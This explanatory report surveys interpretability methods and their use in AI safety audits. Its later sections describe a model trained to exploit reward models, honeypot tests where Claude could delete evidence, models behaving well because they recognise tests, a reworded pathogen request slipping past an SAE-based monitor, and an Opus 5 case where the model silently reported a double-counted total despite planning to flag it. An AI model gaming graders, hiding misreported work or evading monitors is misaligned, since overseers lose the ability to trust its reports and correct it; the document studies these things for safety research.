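Some graphs leave out important parts of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to features that mark the correct option. It could not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. In another case, a user asked in scrambled spelling for malicious software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. Safety engineers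 would particularly like to understand how models handle unusual requests of this kind.

The graph describes the corrected replacement, so researchers have to test it on the original model. They change a group of features there and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the graph's predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation, where 1 would mean the effects were ranked perfectly. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but the errors grew considerably over further layers.

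Anthropic has since released open-source tools for drawing these graphs, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known graph comes from the companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in training.

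In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". Separately, features for "capital" activated a group that Lindsey and colleagues named "say a capital", because it makes the names of capitals more likely. "Texas" and "say a capital" both fed into "say Austin", which raised the probability of the answer. Alongside this two-step route, the graph contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

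The researchers named and grouped the features before any interventions, so they could not adjust the names to fit the results. They then suppressed one group at a time in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activation.

Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" reduced the activity of "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. These results are consistent with two separate routes that meet at the answer. If the model had only memorised the whole sentence, the parts would probably not respond separately.

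The last test replaced the middle step. The researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for "California". Then, in the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that later parts of the model use these features to identify the state and retrieve its capital. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but some needed stronger activation, which suggests that those features fit the mechanism less naturally.

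Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They add that even the successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does, and that the published examples are a biased sample. Because the method's developers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, an assessor could not treat the estimate as the chance that the method would explain a random prompt.

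### Swapping concepts that the model does not mention

In July 2026, Anthropic published a larger set of causal tests in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once. The researchers looked for something with a similar function in Claude. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

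The Jacobian lens is a method for finding a direction for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. It calculates how much a small change in a layer's activations would alter the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. It averages the result over 1,000 prompts so that the direction reflects a general tendency to mention the concept rather than its use in one sentence.

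In one test, Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The "spider" direction was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this for 50 questions with an unstated middle step. The swap made the predicted answer the most likely one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, as one would expect if the model identified the animal first and then used it. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "spider" direction contains some of the answer "8".

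To see whether the lens had found the part of the representation that matters, the researchers also found a direction for each middle step using the difference of means. They split this direction into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation in the original direction, but it had most of the effect:

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed as predicted |
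|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part that lens directions could reproduce | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder worked mainly by altering the lens directions in later layers. This experiment is a better test than a swap alone because it compares two parts of the same representation and then blocks the suspected route between them.

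In another experiment, the effect of swapping two directions depended on the task. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" and "French" directions. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish, and it could still tell that someone had inserted a French sentence. The "Spanish" direction was about equally active in all these tasks, so a probe would have found no important difference between them.

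The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, over a range of layers. When they used the widest range of layers, Claude's accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage. Performance on mathematical problems fell less when Claude wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

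These experiments support the claim that a small set of directions carries concepts that Claude reports on and reasons with, but they don't show that all its reasoning depends on those directions. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, the answer changed as predicted in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swapping numbers worked especially poorly, either because Claude handles them elsewhere or because the lens finds the wrong directions for them. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Some of the link between the directions and what Claude says is built in, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on its words.

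An engineer who monitored these directions would therefore see some of the model's unstated reasoning, but could miss anything the model does by the route it used to continue the Spanish passage. Outside checks are at an early stage. For instance, Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### When patching opens a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can change an output through a route that the network does not normally use. A network with three neurons is enough to show how. Neuron 1 is 1 when a dog is present and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. Neuron 2 is always 0, though the output would respond strongly if it ever changed. Neuron 3 also tracks dogs, and the network really uses it:

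output = 2 × neuron 2 + neuron 3

A researcher runs the network on a photograph without a dog and copies in activity from a run with one:

| What the researcher copies | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

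The direction in the last row appears to explain the output perfectly, even though it excludes the only neuron that matters. The patch reads whether a dog is present from neuron 1 and writes half of the change into neuron 2, which then drives the output. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 models, including in a task where the model must choose the right name to complete a sentence. One check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers do not use and patch again. In the example, this leaves only neuron 2, and the effect disappears.

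In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the examples found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they agreed the work was useful. The dispute is mainly about how common the problem is and what to call it. Either way, an assessor has reason to ask for the check, because the patched output alone is not enough to tell the last two rows of the table apart.

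Choosing directions for their effect on the output, as the Jacobian lens does, is not a complete safeguard. In the three-neuron network, this method would give a direction proportional to (0, 2, 1). Patching along it again produces an output of 1, but four-fifths of the change passes through neuron 2. The lens directions are also active in ordinary runs, and in a sensible order, which is therefore reassuring. In one sum, the intermediate result 21 appeared first, then 42 in a later layer, and then the answer, 49.

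### Strong steering and backup components

Very strong steering can also produce effects that never occur in ordinary use. Suppose a concept's activation is normally between 0 and 5, and a later neuron computes ReLU(activation − 12). The neuron is always off in ordinary use. If a researcher raises the activation to 50, the neuron outputs 38, and the network's behavior then depends on a neuron that the concept never normally activates. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment used very strong steering, so its effects may have arisen in this way.

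The tests of circuit tracing also used activations that don't occur in normal operation, because suppressing a feature usually meant giving it a negative activation, which a transcoder feature never has naturally. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and they describe their validation as very coarse. A more convincing experiment would fix the layers in advance, use strengths that occur in real data and show that the effect grows steadily with strength.

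Ablation can also mislead by making an important component look unnecessary. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention components that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they disabled these, other components that had contributed little took over, and the model still tended to choose the right name.

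A researcher who looked only at the output might have concluded that the original components did nothing. Researchers can detect such backups by measuring what each component adds directly to the output, or by holding later components at their original values during the ablation. Backups also matter to an engineer who wants to disable a dangerous behaviour, because removing the route the network normally uses may leave another intact.

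### From changing an output to explaining it

One successful intervention shows that a concept can change an output, but to show that the concept explains the output, a researcher also has to establish that nothing else was needed. In this stricter test, the researcher keeps the parts named in the explanation and replaces everything else, for example with activations from unrelated inputs. If the output stays the same, those parts were sufficient for that prompt. Running the replacement model without its error terms is a similar test, and even with millions of features, it agreed with the original model on only half of the prompts.

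A claim about all inputs is harder still to show. Suppose engineers take 3,000 random scenes in which the driverless shuttle brakes for a pedestrian, ablate the "pedestrian" direction in each, and find that the shuttle fails to brake every time. By the 3/p rule, they can be 95% confident that the direction is necessary in all but about 1 in 1,000 such scenes.

This is a strong causal result, but it gives no upper bound on how often the shuttle hits someone. The direction may be inactive for a person carrying a large box, or it may be active while another signal, such as one for shadows, cancels its effect on the brakes. The experiment could not have revealed either fault because the engineers only used scenes in which the shuttle already braked.

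## How much of a network has been explained, and has any explanation supported a guarantee?

An engineer needs to know how much of a network an explanation leaves out, because a bound on failures also depends on the parts that no intervention has tested. Researchers measure coverage, the share of a network's activity or behaviour that an explanation accounts for. Some have also tried to turn explanations into mathematical guarantees, with most success on very small networks.

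### Three measures of coverage

Variance explained compares the vectors that an SAE rebuilds with the originals:

variance explained = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average vector)

Templeton and colleagues' SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The unexplained part could be unimportant or could matter a great deal. In Anthropic's concept-swapping experiments, the part of a direction that produced most of the effect accounted for only 10–15% of that direction's variance.

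Loss recovered takes the effect on the output into account. Researchers run the model on the rebuilt vectors and compare the rise in its loss with the rise when they set the activations to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with rebuilt vectors − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.00, the loss with rebuilt vectors is 2.18 and the loss with the activations set to zero is 12.00. The score is 1 − 0.18/10, or 98.2%. If setting the activations to zero had raised the loss only to 3.00, the same SAE would score 82%. A high score can therefore reflect a good SAE or a large rise in loss when the activations are set to zero.

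The third measure, behaviour reproduced, is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same output after the substitution. It was about half for the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on a small model.

All three are usually averages, and an average can hide a complete failure on rare inputs. Suppose that 100 of a million test inputs concern a dangerous chemical, and that an SAE works badly on exactly those. If every input counts equally, the scores might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

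| Measure | 999,900 ordinary inputs | 100 rare inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 95% | 10% | 94.99% |
| Loss recovered | 98% | 0% | 97.99% |
| Same output | 90% | 0% | 89.99% |

If the SAE worked as well on the rare inputs as on the others, each overall score would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points. So an engineer who cares about the chemical has to collect inputs about it and measure coverage on those alone.

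### GPT-4 with one layer replaced

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. When they ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the original activations, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss.

They thought this figure made the SAE look better than it was, because setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to calculate how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss as the altered GPT-4, and found it was 10% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 itself. Loss falls slowly as training compute rises, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute.

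This was the effect of replacing the activations at one point in the model. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Their formulas for how the error falls with dictionary size fitted much better when they included some error that remains however large the dictionary gets.

### Errors that a larger dictionary does not remove

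*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined that remaining error in public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it was far from random. A weighted sum of the original activations predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error. Similar sums, one for each entry of the error vector, predicted 15% to 72% of the vector itself.

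They call the predictable part of the vector "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". Linear error seems to include concepts that the SAE has not yet learned, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows. In the middle layers they studied, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across a wide range of dictionary sizes when the number of active features was held fixed. If that trend continues, a larger dictionary will not remove nonlinear error.

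Nonlinear error also affects what the model does. When Engels and colleagues added each kind of error back to the rebuilt vectors, both reduced the loss roughly in proportion to their size. A new SAE they trained only on nonlinear error reconstructed it less well than a similar SAE reconstructed linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. A more powerful method they tried for choosing which features to activate cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

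Larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones, so a developer whose SAE fails on a particular kind of request can't assume that a bigger one will fix this. But the error on any input is easy to measure, so an engineer could at least treat the explanation as unreliable whenever the error is large.

### Coverage from layer to layer

More recent figures vary enormously with the layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced one layer's activations at a time in Llama-3-8B and tested the model on ordinary web text:

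| Layer replaced | Same most likely next token as the original | Loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.7 |
| 16 | 18% | 10.7 |
| 24 | 47% | 7.9 |
| 30 | 67% | 6.2 |

Uniform guessing would have a loss of 17.0 bits, so replacing layer 4 destroyed nearly everything the model had learned. Replacing early layers did more damage than replacing late ones partly because early errors pass through many later layers, which can amplify them, and partly because the late-layer SAEs were more accurate. The results may understate how well the early-layer SAEs work, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only a fixed number of the strongest features, which may not be the rule the SAEs were trained with.

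Later layers can also be harder to explain. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses crosscoders, which are like SAEs but have one set of features for several layers. In a 33-million-weight model that writes short stories, the share of loss recovered fell from more than 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The two studies use different methods and baselines, so a coverage figure for one layer of one model is a poor guide to other layers or models.

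### Proving that a small network finds the largest number

Coverage scores come from samples, which can miss rare failures. A proof can cover every possible input. For a very small network, such a proof doesn't require an explanation of the network, because a computer can try every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes a much shorter proof possible.

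They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had a single attention layer, no MLP and 8,320 weights. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the networks.

The networks use a simple method. Attention goes mostly to the largest number, because raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, the 50 gets roughly 77% of the attention the two receive. The network then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, in proportion to their attention, so its answer is usually the largest number.

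This structure makes it possible to check many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues proved that a network of this type must be correct on an input such as (50, 12, 31, 7) if it is correct on certain simpler inputs. Each simpler input has the same largest number and the same last number, and includes at most one of the other numbers, which may be repeated, as in (50, 12, 12, 7) and (50, 31, 31, 7). The simpler inputs also settle many other cases, so the number of cases to check scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴.

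Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, the researchers could treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume that the network faces the worst member. This saves work but makes the guarantee weaker:

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
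| Check the simpler inputs | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the network also helped to limit the loss of accuracy. The proof in the last row uses the fact that some parts of the calculation hardly vary with some of the inputs. Without this step, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

The second proof takes about four million times less work than running every input, but it guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1 in 21, while the real rate is about 1 in 1,250. The explanation wasn't necessary for this network, because running every input was feasible and gave a better result. That is impossible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts.

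### Using proofs to grade explanations

Gross and colleagues found that networks that followed the simple method more closely tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same type. The tightness of a bound can therefore help to judge an explanation, because an explanation that merely sounds right will not produce a tight bound.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies this test to networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of a few objects into one. It proposes a new explanation of these networks that gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds than the several existing explanations, which is evidence that the earlier ones missed something.

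*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines an MLP, a component that the max-of-four networks lacked, in a network that does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It describes the MLP as approximating an integral, the area under a curve, and aims to bound the MLP's behaviour from its weights, without running it on every input. For an MLP with 512 neurons that reads and writes vectors of 128 numbers, checking 10,000 inputs directly takes about 655 million steps. A method that processes each weight once and then does one step per input takes about 76,000.

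### Why small leftovers ruin a proof

A proof requires more pessimistic assumptions than the tests of sufficiency described earlier. Unless researchers can show otherwise, they must assume that the unexplained parts of the network take the most harmful values.

Suppose an explanation leaves 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are independent, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 1. But a worst-case proof has to allow for all the signs being the same, which gives a total of 100. Gross and colleagues found this problem even in their tiny networks. When they approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. Estimates of what typically happens could replace worst-case proofs,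 but an assessor would then have to trust that nothing unusual is going on.

Errors can also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* sets out how a proof for a larger model might work, using this rule:

error bound after a layer = (amplification factor × error bound before it) + new error

A layer's amplification factor is the largest factor by which it can enlarge the difference between two inputs. If every layer has a factor of 2 and adds a new error of 0.01, the bound on the accumulated error is about 10 after 10 layers and more than 10 million after 30.

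Much of the new error arises because features interact. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's total and another contributes −2. The neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1, but calculating each feature's effect separately and adding the results gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. The study therefore tests crosscoders trained to make one feature dominate each neuron on each input. Keeping only the dominant feature in these crosscoders preserved 63% of the loss that the whole crosscoder recovered in the second layer, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

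For the 33-million-weight model, this approach gave useful bounds within individual MLP layers, but the bounds for the whole model were vacuous, meaning true but too weak to rule anything out.

### Designing networks that are easier to explain

Another option is to train a network with few connections to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study from OpenAI, describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of each model as they could without harming its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

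Each circuit could also perform its task alone, and removing it from an otherwise intact model severely damaged performance. This is better evidence than a successful intervention on one direction, because it shows that the circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the task. The evidence applies only to the task the researchers chose and the examples they used, and the same weights may do something else on other inputs.

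A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. Zero weights need no explanation, so a large share of the whole model is interpretable in this sense.

Designing a system so that people can check it is normal practice in safety engineering, and it may be a more realistic route to assurance than explaining a network after it has been trained. But companies want to use the most capable models, which they train without requiring them to be checkable. OpenAI's researchers have tried to address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with simple conversions between their activations. The sparse model could then help explain the ordinary one, as long as the conversions are accurate.

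### Tiny networks that resist explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has instead made the problem as small as possible. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, all trained on tasks with exact rules.

The largest network in the collection that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. The next largest that its researchers had spent substantial effort on had 432 weights, and they had not fully understood it. ARC did not think the field was close to fully understanding the collection. It argues that researchers will probably need to be able to understand networks with a few hundred weights easily before they can hope to understand a language model completely.

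The max-of-four networks are 19 times larger than the one ARC failed to fully understand, yet Gross and colleagues could explain them well enough to prove something useful. Size is therefore not the only thing that makes a network hard to explain. Networks learn simpler methods for some tasks than for others. The standard of explanation also matters, because an explanation can support a rough bound while leaving a good deal of noise unexplained, whereas ARC sought full understanding, which is more demanding.

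### Guarantees for sparse autoencoders

Two studies from 2026 provide guarantees for real language models by asking for much less than a full explanation. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's framework concerns a model's average loss. They first collect every feature that is active on a separate set of calibration texts. They then run the model on the SAE's reconstruction, using only those features, and combine four quantities:

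average loss of the original model ≤ loss with the restricted SAE + change in loss caused by the SAE + allowance for missing features + sampling margin

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 test passages, the bound is 6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 + 0.75, or about 7.9 bits per token, at 95% confidence. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count this as informative because it is well below the 17.0 bits of uniform guessing. For layers 4 to 16, no amount of test data could have brought the bound below 17.0.

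The SAE doesn't strengthen the guarantee because, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out, measuring the original model's loss directly gives a tighter bound of 5.5 bits. They derive a bound through the SAE to test whether it preserves enough of the model's behaviour to support any bound at all. The result concerns only predictions, and an SAE with meaningless features could also meet the bound.

The bound also assumes that the test passages are independent random samples of the text the model will be used on. Here they were 32-token extracts from a collection of web pages. This assumption matters for the allowance for missing features. With 0.28 million tokens of calibration text, 25% of the test passages needed a feature that the calibration text had not activated. This fell to 0.3% with 2.24 million tokens. Requests from attackers, or from users in an unfamiliar situation, could need missing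 features much more often. Because the guarantee is for average loss, it also puts no useful limit on how often the model produces a rare, harmful output.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) study the worst case in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They begin with a request about cultivating a pathogen. The most active SAE features relate to pathogens, so a safety monitor based on those features would block the request. After a slight rewording, the most active features relate to workplace culture, and the monitor would allow the request.

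They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence to see how common such changes are. They scored the match with the same ratio as Network Dissection's overlap score. After they replaced a single word with a synonym, the average score across layers was 0.37 for GPT-2's SAEs (about 11 of 20 features shared) and 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B's (about 17 of 20). Other rewordings might reduce the overlap further. The SAEs may not cause all of these changes, because GPT-2's predicted next word also changed after 21% of the single-synonym replacements.

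Ladner and Althoff then used formal verification, which can prove a property for every point in a continuous region. For each sentence and layer, they built a region around the activation vectors produced by reworded versions. They then looked for the smallest number δ for which they could prove this statement:

for every vector in the region, no entry of the rebuilt vector differs from the original by more than δ

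In an early layer of GPT-2, δ was typically below 1, but rewording a sentence can change GPT-2's activations by about that much. In later layers the error was larger. A direct search also found vectors with larger errors there, so the increase was not just a weakness of the proof. Retraining one SAE with verification in mind reduced its proven bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive every rewording.

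The proofs treat each layer separately. The regions come from sampled activation vectors, so they may not contain every vector the model could produce from a reworded sentence. To cover the whole model, the researchers would have to prove that each layer's output always falls inside the region used for the next layer. In the layer with the retrained SAE, the region was still about five times too small.

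### Rules written in terms of concepts

These guarantees concern loss or reconstruction error, whereas safety requirements are about things in the world, such as pedestrians. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal et al., 2024) proposes a way to write formal rules for image classifiers in terms of concepts. A rule might require that whenever the network answers "truck", the concept "wheels" is stronger than the concept "ears".

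A classifier has no built-in score for "wheels", so the researchers use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to get one. They fit a map from the classifier's activation vectors to CLIP's, then measure how closely the mapped vector matches CLIP's representation of the word. This turns the rule into a statement about activation vectors, which a computer can check over a whole region.

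A proof about how a network responds to a concept is only as useful as the mapping from neuron activations to that concept. Suppose a driving network has two neurons, x₁ and x₂, and brakes when 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ is above 0.9. An engineer fits a "pedestrian" score from daytime photographs and gets 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. The rule that the network must brake whenever this score exceeds 1 holds for every possible activation vector, because the network already brakes above 0.9. At night, a real pedestrian produces the vector (0.2, 0.5). The score is 0.46, so the network doesn't brake, but the rule still holds because it only covers scores above 1.

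In assurance-case terms, the argument is valid but not sound. The premise that the score detects pedestrians needs separate evidence, which usually comes from testing on a limited set of photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that two collections of photographs gave almost unrelated directions for the same concept, which is a reason for caution. A formal proof can show how the network responds to the score, but not whether the score measures what its name suggests.

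### How large are these networks?

Companies rarely disclose the size of their leading models. The largest open models covered by the public SAE collections described earlier have 27 billion weights, which makes them a useful, if modest, comparison:

| Network | Weights | What researchers have established | How many times larger a 27-billion-weight model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AlgZoo network that ARC understood | 32 | More or less full understanding | 840 million |
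| AlgZoo network that ARC did not fully understand | 432 | Partial understanding | 62 million |
| Max-of-four transformer | 8,320 | Accuracy of at least 95% over all inputs, on average | 3.2 million |
| Story-writing model | 33 million | Useful bounds for single MLP layers only | 820 |
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 124 million | Worst-case SAE error for one layer at a time, near chosen sentences | 220 |
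| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | Average loss on random web text, by way of an SAE | 3.4 |

The bottom row has the weakest connection to an explanation, even though its scale looks close to that of deployed models, because the bound is tighter without the SAE. In the table, only the result for the max-of-four transformers uses an explanation to guarantee a whole network's accuracy on every input. A 27-billion-weight model is about three million times larger than these transformers, and worst-case errors tend to accumulate as layers are added.

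The task is also much easier to specify. Every set of four numbers has a largest member, so Gross and colleagues could define a correct answer exactly before trying to prove anything. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful reply from a language model. Even a proof method that worked at full scale would need such a definition, or would have to rely on a learned concept of harm whose accuracy was uncertain.

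## What do these findings contribute to safety audits and safety cases today?

Evidence from inside language models has begun to help investigators look for problems during safety audits, sometimes by revealing things that behavioural tests had missed. It plays a much smaller part in safety cases, which also depend on what investigators failed to find.

### Searching for a planted objective

An audit of an ordinary model is hard to judge because nobody knows what the audit should have found. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving a model a hidden objective and asking other researchers to discover it.

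The researchers first trained the model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also began to exploit others that were described only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

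Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included SAE features, prompts designed to provoke unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data.

The game shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, and it suggests that access matters a great deal. The contribution of SAE features is less clear, because every successful team could also search the training data, which described the supposed flaws in plain English. A real unwanted objective might leave no such documents. The game also involved only one model and one objective, so we can't infer from it how often auditors would succeed with others.

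### Does Claude behave well because it suspects a test?

A system card is a company's report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals.

The audit addressed a weakness in behavioural tests. Some of these tests use honeypots, invented scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. In one, Claude works for a company that has been sharing confidential material, and Claude could delete the evidence before an inspection. Claude did not misbehave in any of 100 honeypots, but in more than 80% of them it said the scenario looked like a test, so it might have behaved worse if it had thought the situations were real.

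Anthropic trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On the honeypots, activity had increased most in a feature that researchers had labelled "fake or suspicious content". They then suppressed 14 directions that might help Claude recognise a test, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real.

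| Scenarios | Claude mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, model unaltered | Misbehaviour, most effective direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The first row matters for assurance. By the 3/p rule, 100 trials without misbehaviour would support the claim that Claude misbehaves in less than about 3% of similar scenarios. That inference assumes that Claude behaves in the trials as it would in real use. The intervention produced rates well above 3%, so the assumption is doubtful, and an engineer who looked only at the original results would have been too confident.

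Suppressing ten random SAE features by the same amount produced no misbehaviour, which makes general damage to the model a less likely explanation. But Anthropic chose the strength of the intervention by trial and error, and could not rule out that a direction mixed awareness of tests with ethical behaviour. In one case, Claude deleted files without any visible reasoning about whether it should, so the intervention may also have impaired its reasoning. The 8–9% is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude would misbehave in real use, especially since the scenarios were designed to tempt it.

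Some evidence was reassuring. Even when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested, the final model misbehaved less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the research-sabotage scenarios. When the altered model did misbehave, it was mostly following harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own aims. None of the features that changed most during training represented deception or secrecy. However, Anthropic cautioned that its experiments were "far from airtight".

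### Later system cards

Anthropic continued these analyses with Claude Opus 4.5, monitoring features for signs of deception by omission and again trying to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. In February 2026, it also tried activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for investigating the behaviour of Opus 4.6.

Internal evidence sometimes made encouraging behavioural results look less reassuring. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 did, but *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the system card's warning that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Counting how often a model mentions being tested may therefore underestimate how often it recognises a test.

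Later system cards report similar findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 finds that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. For the more capable Mythos 5, Anthropic found signs that the model represented some reckless or destructive actions as transgressive while carrying them out. This would rule out one innocent explanation, that the model did not recognise what it was doing.

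Researchers now also study a wider range of concepts. *White-Box Interpretability*, hugobowne's summary of the methods applied to Claude Mythos Preview, reports SAE features in that model labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The researchers used gradients to identify which features affected the output, rather than relying only on which were most active.

The most detailed recent examples come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. A Claude model examined transcripts using a natural language autoencoder, the tool that describes activation vectors in sentences, and looked for places where these descriptions conflicted with the model's visible reasoning or contained something the reasoning left out.

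While auditing expenses in one task, Opus 5 noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would include both and mention the overlap. At the same tokens, the tool's descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

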